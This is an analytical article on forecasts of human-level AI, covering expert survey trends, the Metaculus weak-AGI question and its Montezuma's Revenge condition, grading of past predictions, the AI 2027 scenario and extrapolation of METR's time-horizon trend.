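This works out at a chance of about 1.5% a year. Eight years pass, HLMI does not arrive, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The probability of waiting at least another 45 years is then:

$$P(T > 53 \mid T > 8) = \frac{2^{-53/45}}{2^{-8/45}} = 2^{-45/45} = 0.5$$

The median date is still 45 years away, so it has moved from 2061 to 2069. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave 2042, 27 years earlier.

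Assuming a constant chance is a simplification, but it fits the 2016 forecast fairly well. It implies a 10% chance of HLMI within seven years, and the researchers' combined forecast was 10% within nine. The median would also have moved later under any other assumption, because years that pass without HLMI remove probability only from the early end of the forecast. Someone confident that HLMI would arrive close to 2061 would have moved their median by less than eight years.

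The same calculation for each round, starting from the wait that researchers gave in the previous one, shows when they changed their minds:

| Round | Wait in the previous round | Date with no news | Reported date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 years | 2067 | 2059 | 8 years earlier |
| 2023 | 37 years | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 24 years | 2048 | 2042 | 6 years earlier |

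The first difference built up over six years, and the other two over about 14 months each. Before 2022, researchers were becoming more optimistic by a little over a year per year. Over the next 14 months, they did so roughly eight times as fast.

This also counts against Alexander's suspicion that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right, whatever the date. If they did this for HLMI, the predicted wait would have stayed at 45 years, but it has fallen to 18.

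### Games or language models?

AI Impacts ran its first round in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and more than a year after DQN appeared in *Nature*. Researchers knew about both results when they answered, so the 2061 date already reflects any effect those results had on their expectations. No earlier round asked the same question, so there is no earlier date to compare it with.

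The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the best test of how the next game results affected forecasts. They collected most of their answers in September and October 2019, after AlphaStar had beaten MaNa and OpenAI Five had beaten OG, but before OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3. Their median date was 2060, and the same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers. With no news, the median should have moved to 2061, so three years of game results had apparently brought it forward by one year. Even that change may be due to the question, because the 2019 definition was easier to meet.

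They also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original HLMI question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With no news it would have moved only to 2065, so these researchers had, if anything, become more pessimistic. The group is small and the change is not statistically significant. It does at least rule out one defence of the theory that games mattered, which is that returning respondents became more optimistic but newcomers with later dates hid the change.

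By this method, the even-chance date for a machine writing a *New York Times* bestseller had already moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have been the reason.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation moved from 2138 to 2164. That is 20 years later than 2144, the date that would have kept full automation as many years away as it was in 2016. The other wording shows researchers growing more optimistic over the same period, so neither trend is very reliable.

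Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell by about 35% under both wordings, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) dates the earlier answers to between June and August 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and the more capable GPT-4 the following March, before the next round of the survey in October 2023.

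Neither the wider sample in 2023 nor the wording of the question explains the drop. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later dates, but even the half of respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 expected a shorter wait than both halves combined had in 2022.

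Timing alone can't prove that language models caused the change. Two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves towards regulation came in the same 14 months, and researchers may have been responding to the alarm as well as to the technology. AI Impacts did not ask them why they had changed their minds.

The forecasts for individual tasks are consistent with a general change of mood. On average, the dates for the 32 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2022 came forward by only one year, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had worked out their HLMI date from the tasks that machines still couldn't do, a 13-year drop in that date would be surprising. However, respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the task dates had much less room to come forward.

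Language models remain the best explanation for the drop. The most obvious change was that a machine could now hold a conversation, write a program and pass an exam. No result in games since 2016 seems to have had a comparable effect. Researchers had good reason to react more strongly to language models, because a single model could make a decent attempt at hundreds of the tasks that the definition of HLMI covers, while Agent57 and AlphaStar showed what a great deal of practice could do in one game at a time.

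Researchers gave the 2042 date before nearly all of the progress of 2025 and 2026, including all progress on ARC-AGI-3. A survey held now would probably produce an earlier date, but how much earlier is unknown.

### A newer panel with a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

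These dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, although the panel had seen another 16 months of progress. The condition makes the gap look smaller than it is. The experts' median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all was 80%, and half of that falls before 2050:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

Without the condition, then, the experts gave AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, and their even-chance date would be later still. (Multiplying two medians like this is only approximate, since they may come from different people.)

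The dates differ partly because they are for different events. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panelists must agree that it exists. HLMI only has to be feasible, which could be true years before anyone builds such a system and a sceptical panel accepts it. The panel's question also refers to occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents give much later dates when asked about occupations. But leaving out physical work should make the panel's AGI easier to reach than HLMI. The net effect is hard to judge, but the panel's date of 2050 lies between the 2042 and 2098 that AI Impacts got from its two questions.

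A lack of forecasting skill is a less likely explanation, because the superforecasters' date is only three years earlier than the experts'. The panel does expect AI to have large effects before 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, its median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The panel may be too cautious, since its experts have tended to underestimate short-run progress on benchmarks.

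The most recent poll points the other way. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which puts the median respondent's date between 2029 and 2031. The poll can't be added to AI Impacts' series as a seventh row, because the sample is small and the definition of AGI is different. It requires a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, but not every task, and it sets no condition on cost. The answers are also not very consistent with each other. 52.4% of the researchers said that AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must either expect that breakthrough within five years or believe that AGI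 exists without it.

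## Why does a Metaculus forecast of general AI depend on an Atari game?

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. Since January 2020 its users have been forecasting when a single AI system will first meet four conditions, one of which is to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. People often quote the resulting date as a forecast of general AI. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, although AI had improved a great deal between the two forecasts.

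### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each Metaculus forecaster uses sliders to draw a curve that spreads probability over all the possible dates. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves, as AI Impacts does with its survey answers, but gives more weight to more recent curves.

Suppose three people put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the median of the combined forecast is the end of 2028, which is not the median of any of the three individual forecasts. If the first forecast is the newest and counts double, the average rises to (2 × 80 + 60 + 10) ÷ 4 = 57.5% and the combined median moves earlier, without anyone changing their forecast.

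The forecast also has a wide spread around its median. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,674 forecasters. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of success before 9 January 2026 and a 25% chance of no success by 5 June 2030.

### The four conditions

The question originally had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus later changed the headline to "weakly general AI" but kept the conditions, each of which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet easily:

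1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The silver prize was for a convincing conversation in text alone, and no program ever won it.
2. It scores at least 90% on Winograd-style sentences, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the sofa. Change the last word to "narrow" and "it" becomes the door.
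3. It matches a student at the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or name the objects on the screen as it plays. This requirement is meant to exclude systems that simply combine a separate program for each test.

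A developer can settle the question with a demonstration, or just with a confident and credible statement that an existing system could meet the conditions. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so the answer could be a date in the past.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that only the Atari condition remained. He is probably right about what the models can do, but the question also allows no more than nine SAT exams in a model's training data, and the huge collections of internet text that developers use surely contain more. Bettors in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, doubted that any company would remove SAT questions from its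 training data just to satisfy Metaculus. Read literally, the conditions may therefore exclude every commercial model, however well it plays the game.

### Why the game is hard

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game, the player explores an underground pyramid full of ladders, ropes, traps and locked doors. The score stays at zero until the player reaches the first key. To get there, the player must climb down a ladder, jump across to a rope and get past a rolling skull, and loses a life after a bad jump. If the route needed just ten correct choices in a row from the 18 joystick actions, a program pressing at random would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion (18¹⁰) attempts. The real route takes many more actions, though the player can make some mistakes and still reach the key.

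The first level is still hard after the player gets the first key. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing it takes three of the four keys, and the player has to save two of them until the third-to-last room. A program that opens every door as soon as it can may therefore get stuck much later, with no indication of which door it should have left closed.

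A program can finish the level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, which wouldn't meet the Metaculus condition. A high score is even weaker evidence that a program has met it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of exploration by tree search, reports a bug in the room with the torch. If the player jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so a program can repeat the trick forever without visiting any new rooms. The researchers had to add a check that discarded any copy of their agent that triggered the bug.

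### What programs have achieved

Most successful methods, including Agent57, give the program an extra reward for exploring. OpenAI's random network distillation, or RND, announced in October 2018, does this with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to predict the first one's output for each screen *s*, and the prediction error becomes the reward:

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

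Here *f* is the fixed network and *f̂* the one that learns. After many visits to a room, the second network predicts well and the bonus shrinks. A new room looks unfamiliar, so the error is large and the program gets a reward for going there. OpenAI reported that RND scored above the average human and occasionally found all 24 rooms, but it needed something like two billion frames of play. The limit of 100 hours allows far less:

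100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames

Go-Explore, which came from Uber's AI laboratory soon afterwards, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, picks one, returns to it and explores from there. In its best-known form, it returns by loading a saved state of the emulator, so it doesn't have to survive the whole route again on every attempt. This makes the search efficient, but a player with only the standard controls can't do it, and the frame count leaves out the frames it would take to play back to each place.

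*TopoExplore* (2026) tests a version of Go-Explore that favours gaps the program has travelled around but not entered. The new version found its fifth room after 0.69 million frames, against 0.99 million for ordinary Go-Explore, but this lead had faded by two million frames. Ordinary Go-Explore eventually found all 24 rooms in 62% of runs, typically after 42 million frames, and the new version did so in 60%, typically after 43 million. Ordinary Go-Explore reached five rooms in under five hours of play but typically needed about 194 hours to find all 24.

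Researchers have also looked for better kinds of curiosity. A program that seeks out whatever it can't predict may get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces a method called LPM, which rewards a program for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The researchers also rebuilt NGU, the predecessor of Agent57, and it scored no points in 50 million steps. They had no official code to work from, so this result may partly reflect their version.

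The table compares these results with the limit. A step usually covers four frames, so the table gives a range of hours for LPM and RND, calculated with one frame per step at the low end and four at the high end.

| Method | Play | Hours | Multiple of the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM (2025) | 20 million steps | 93–370 | 0.9–3.7 | First meaningful scores |
| RND, same test | 50 million steps | 231–926 | 2.3–9.3 | First meaningful scores |
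| Go-Explore, 2026 test | 42 million frames | 194 | 1.9 | All 24 rooms in 62% of runs |
| TopoExplore (2026) | 43 million frames | 199 | 2.0 | All 24 rooms in 60% of runs |
| MEME (2022) | Up to 390 million frames | 1,806 | 18 | Above the human tester |
| RND (2018) | About 2 billion frames | About 9,000 | About 90 | Occasionally all 24 rooms |
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 78 billion frames | 361,000 | 3,600 | Above the human tester |

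The figures for Agent57 and MEME are for whichever Atari game took them longest, so Montezuma's Revenge may have needed fewer frames. Go-Explore is closest to the limit of 21.6 million frames. Its figure of 42 million is a median, so a few runs may have finished within the limit. But it fails in more than a third of runs, and it can't hold a conversation or take an exam.

### Two narrower forecasts

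Metaculus also asked about the game on its own, in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017). Forecasters had until August 2018 to answer, and their last median was June 2019. How good that forecast was depends on what counts as competency. RND passed the average human score in October 2018, eight months before the median date. But if competency means all 24 rooms within 100 hours, June 2019 was at least seven years too early. Brundage had earlier made a wrong forecast about the game, expecting a reliable score above 120% in 2017.

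A later question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), cuts the practice time to half an hour, or 108,000 frames. Go-Explore used 42 million, almost 400 times as many. In May 2025, the median answer from 61 forecasters was 29 January 2026, though another copy of the page gives 28 February 2026. Both dates have passed, and nobody seems to have published a system that learns the game within that limit.

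These forecasts seem inconsistent with the main one. Anyone who expected a program to learn the game in half an hour by early 2026 should have expected one to learn it in 100 hours even sooner. Yet the main question's median at the time was May 2027. Either the 61 forecasters were unusually optimistic about the game, or people expected something else to cause the delay, such as the requirement for a single system.

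### A stricter question without the game

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which doesn't involve Atari. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its conditions, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try hard to expose the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, it must also assemble a model car and do well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

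Language models do best on the exams and the programming, while robotics is further behind. The car requirement can therefore delay this question's resolution in roughly the same way that Montezuma's Revenge can delay the other's. A company could have an extraordinarily capable language model and still be unable to settle the question because it lacks a robot that can do the car task.

### How the dates moved

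The main question's median fell steeply in its early years. The Decoder reported that it had dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The median was 18 October 2025 when someone opened the Manifold market on weak AGI. It then drifted later, though not steadily. An undated copy with 1,523 forecasters, so probably from before 2025, shows a median of October 2027, which is later than the medians of July and August 2025. Other dates in the table come from the October 2025, February 2026 and March 2026 copies.

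| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probably before 2025 | 21 October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

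Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while the date for the stricter question moved only three months later. If forecasters had simply become more pessimistic about AI progress, the stricter question's date would probably have moved by more than three months.

### Why a date can move later while models improve

The passage of time is enough to explain the delay, just as it would have pushed back Legg's date and the surveys' dates if nothing else had changed. The curve of August 2025 put 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026 and 50% before 19 April 2027. Drawing a straight line between those points puts about 36% before 26 July 2026. No system had qualified by then, so with no other news the new median would be the middle of what remained:

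$$0.36 + \frac{1 - 0.36}{2} = 0.68$$

The old curve reaches 68% around the middle of 2029, but the median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier. Forecasters had therefore become somewhat more optimistic over the year, even though their median date moved later. The forecast for the stricter question put much less probability on the near future, so a year without success moved its date much less.

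This calculation is rough. Some of the 36% probably came from people who had not updated old forecasts, and a little of it could still prove right because the question allows a past date.

The question may also still be open because few laboratories have any reason to attempt the game under these rules, since success would mainly settle a question on Metaculus. An attempt could also be slow. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, or 5.4 million in 100 hours, and a language model that took one second over each would need about two months. The rules allow this because they count only time in the game, and a good player wouldn't need all 100 hours.

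The forecast can fall even as models improve, if nobody runs the test. Suppose forecasters see a 70% chance that some model will be good enough by 2028 and a 60% chance that someone will then run the test, for a combined chance of 42%. A year later the models are much better, so forecasters raise the first chance to 95%. But nobody has tried the test, so they lower the second to 40%, and the combined chance falls to 38%.

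The single-system clause was a serious obstacle in 2020, when GPT-3 handled only text and Agent57 only played Atari games. It matters less now that one model can read text, look at images and operate a computer. It could still cause an argument if a model built a separate Atari player, because the judges would have to decide whether the model itself had learned the game. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote its own programs to get through ARC-AGI-3's mazes. One bettor on Manifold gave the game and this clause as the two reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025.

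### Four tests or a forecast of AGI?

Critics accept that the four tests are a reasonable thing to forecast, but they object that people see "general AI" in the headline and repeat the date as though it were about AGI. Some critics also doubt that all the forecasters have read the conditions. If some forecasters are predicting when the four tests will be passed and others when their own idea of AGI will arrive, the median mixes forecasts of two different events.

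Defenders reply that regular users of Metaculus know to check the conditions. One defender thinks that without the game, the question would describe something far from AGI. The other three conditions are close to what a language model is trained to do, whereas the game was supposed to require learning something new from limited experience.

Others think the question should already count as answered. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls it "resolved in spirit" since 2020, chiefly because of GPT-3 and Agent57. This is hard to accept, since they were separate systems and Agent57 used far more play than the rules allow. There is a better case in a test of Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, on a simple platform game that the tester built. Operator corrected its mistakes, tried new strategies and took advice, and the tester concluded that it met the condition's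 original purpose. But the tester also thought the real game's graphics and controls were far beyond Operator.

The critics are right about the headline. Metaculus said in 2020 that its definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in a separate question about matching humans. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Playing the Atari game may also be unnecessary for doing most jobs well.

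The defenders' argument was strong in 2020 but has weakened since. DQN and Agent57 started each game knowing nothing, so 100 hours limited how much they could learn. A language model has probably read maps and walkthroughs of a game this old, and the rules limit only the number of SAT exams in its training data. Gemini's attempts at Pokémon showed that such knowledge can mislead as well as help, and timing a jump past a skull still takes practice. Even so, a new platform game of the same size, with no guides online, would now test learning better than Montezuma's Revenge.

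## How accurate have forecasts of human-level AI been so far?

Nobody can yet judge most forecasts of human-level AI, because their dates have not arrived. Nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, including several for 2025 by heads of AI companies. On tests of particular skills, however, experts have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it.

As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, AGI would be a one-time event, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. For now, people can only look at predicted dates that have passed, shorter-term forecasts by the same groups, and trends in what AI systems can do.

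### Old predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 gave a date of 2010.

Some early researchers were less hopeful. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, fewer than a third of participants in Donald Michie's 1972 survey expected human-level AI by 1992. Almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was 50 years away, or 2022, which has also passed.

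The best-known study of such predictions is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the 50% date where there was one. He and Sotala then tested two popular theories:

- **People predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.** For 55 predictions they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death, so the theory failed.
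- **AI is always about 20 years away.** Of 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead. So were 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

They concluded that experts were no better at this than anyone else. That conclusion rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column they had apparently used recorded how people reached their dates, and "expert authority" was one possible answer. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted again with proper groups:

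| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, although the numbers are small. The recount doesn't show which group is most accurate. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated the original conclusion in 2026, ten years after the correction.)

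The evidence is stronger that people prefer dates about 20 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, finds that people expected similar waits before and after 2000. A forecast date that keeps receding is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems. Suppose someone believed from 1972 to 2012 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving within the next 20 years, with the same chance in every year. They would have given 40 years without it a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%. The long wait suggests that people were too optimistic, but it wouldn't have been a shocking result.

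Counting failed forecasts can't show which forecasters are good either. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and a forecaster can avoid failure just by naming a later date.

### What company heads said about 2025 and 2026

Recent claims by people who run AI companies had much shorter deadlines. jessicata records the wording of most of the claims below in *2025 in ai predictions*, a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong, and judges those due in 2025. The Altman entry comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which gives only a short paraphrase. The ledger's verdicts deserve some caution because it uses AI models to check some of them.

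| Who | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the ledger |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI", about Meta's coding agents | During 2026 | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
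| Musk | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by late 2026 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | For any job done on a screen, AI can "do it better, faster, and cheaper" | End of 2026 | Not met by late 2026 |

The last two claims go further than Legg's minimal AGI, and in September 2026 he still thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved even that.

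Amodei's claim started an argument about what he meant. Readers of jessicata's list suggested that he might have been counting lines of code, an easier target because a short script can produce millions of them. jessicata thought the code that large technology companies actually adopt was a better measure, and that AI wrote less than 90% of it. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. So eight months after the deadline, even Amodei's own company apparently had not reached 90%. He correctly predicted a very large increase, and his main error was about its speed.

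Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI systems" for late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. One reader pointed out that this forecast is weaker than it sounds, because the systems would handle tasks that take laureates hours, days or perhaps weeks, while a discovery worth a Nobel Prize takes years.

jessicata found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had expected too much. There were exceptions, including one of jessicata's own, which had underestimated language models at a word puzzle. jessicata also warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive.

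### The 2022 tournament

Asking experts a fixed list of questions gives a fairer picture, because nobody can pick out the most striking forecasts afterwards. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are known.

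Four of them were about AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

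| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures seem to give the chance of progress at least this fast. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% rather than 100%, because progress would beat expectations half the time. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the experts about once in 25. But better language models raised all four results together, so it is more accurate to say that both groups underestimated one large development, though the experts did so by less.

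The scores may also overstate progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a test in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. Forecasters who underestimated MMLU scores may therefore have underestimated the models' real ability by less. This objection applies less easily to the olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

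The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had mentioned this danger in 2017, citing a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

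A later Forecasting Research Institute panel made a similar mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. The test's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more.

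### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress from 2025 to 2027. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress further. The group included many numbers in the story so that people could check it.

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that progress on those numbers in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It later put the pace nearer 75%. If either ratio stayed constant, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch as follows:

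- At 65%: 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, so the story's last events would come in mid-2029.
- At 75%: 33 ÷ 0.75 = 44 months, so they would come around the end of 2028.

A constant ratio is a doubtful assumption, because the story depends on progress speeding up. If AI contributes less to research than the group expected, the delay could grow with each step. In a reply to a reader, the group conceded that its estimate of this contribution was too high for early 2025 and about right for late 2025. When it wrote the story, it didn't know about a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

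Predictions about 2025 were also not very hard to get right. *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a LessWrong comment, objects to praise for *AI 2027*'s predictions about the middle of 2025, which were made only a few months ahead. The commenter adds that the scenario was always faster than its authors' median forecast, which makes it awkward to grade. It described one possible future, so the authors could be wrong about its dates and still have reasonable views. In April 2025, their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming was roughly 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, later published a calculation based on his median assumptions that put a similar milestone in May 2031.

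### Records that include the misses

People remember Legg's forecast of 2028 because it now looks possible. But the dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection are often decades apart, so whichever year human-level AI arrives, somebody will probably have predicted a date close to it. One correct date picked out afterwards is therefore poor evidence of skill, and a list of forecasts written in advance and graded in full is better evidence.

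Brooks, the roboticist in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has kept such a list since 1 January 2018. He gave dates for developments in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh update. The next one, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, covers what he "nearly got wrong" and what he had missed eight years before. It also adds predictions on five subjects, including humanoid robots and large language models.

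Brooks is a well-known sceptic who keeps his old dates in public view, which is unusual and admirable. But he grades himself, and much of his list is about cars and rockets, so his record so far is better evidence of how quickly new technology comes into use than of when human-level AI will arrive. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables, partly because few of the dates in them were still to come and partly because technology had gone in directions nobody had expected. He will continue the yearly reviews without them.

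Gary Marcus, another sceptic, reports a better score in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, where he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. One of his 2025 predictions was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had listed with Brundage, and jessicata agreed that none had. Marcus expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. It is easier to predict that something dramatic won't happen within a year than that a particular thing will, so Marcus's 94% doesn't make him the better forecaster. To compare them, both would have to give probabilities for the same questions.

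### METR's time horizon

Since simple trends do well against human forecasters, many people now base their forecasts of human-level AI on the trend in METR's time horizon. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to the system. The longer a task takes people, the less often the system succeeds. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

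The 50% time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Estimates of how fast it doubles depend on the years included. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Other fits for the period since 2019 go up to 207 days, or about seven months.

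The time to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time *d* multiplied by the number of doublings needed. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so starting from 12 hours:

$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8\,d$$

At 89 days per doubling, this takes 338 days, and AI systems reach month-long tasks in January 2027. At 207 days, it takes 786 days, and they get there in April 2028. Both dates are for success half the time. An employer would want more, so it is worth doing the same sum for METR's 80% horizon, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026:

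| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | October 2027 | August 2029 |

The choice of years and success rate moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. An error in the starting value matters less, because halving that value would delay the date by only one doubling time.

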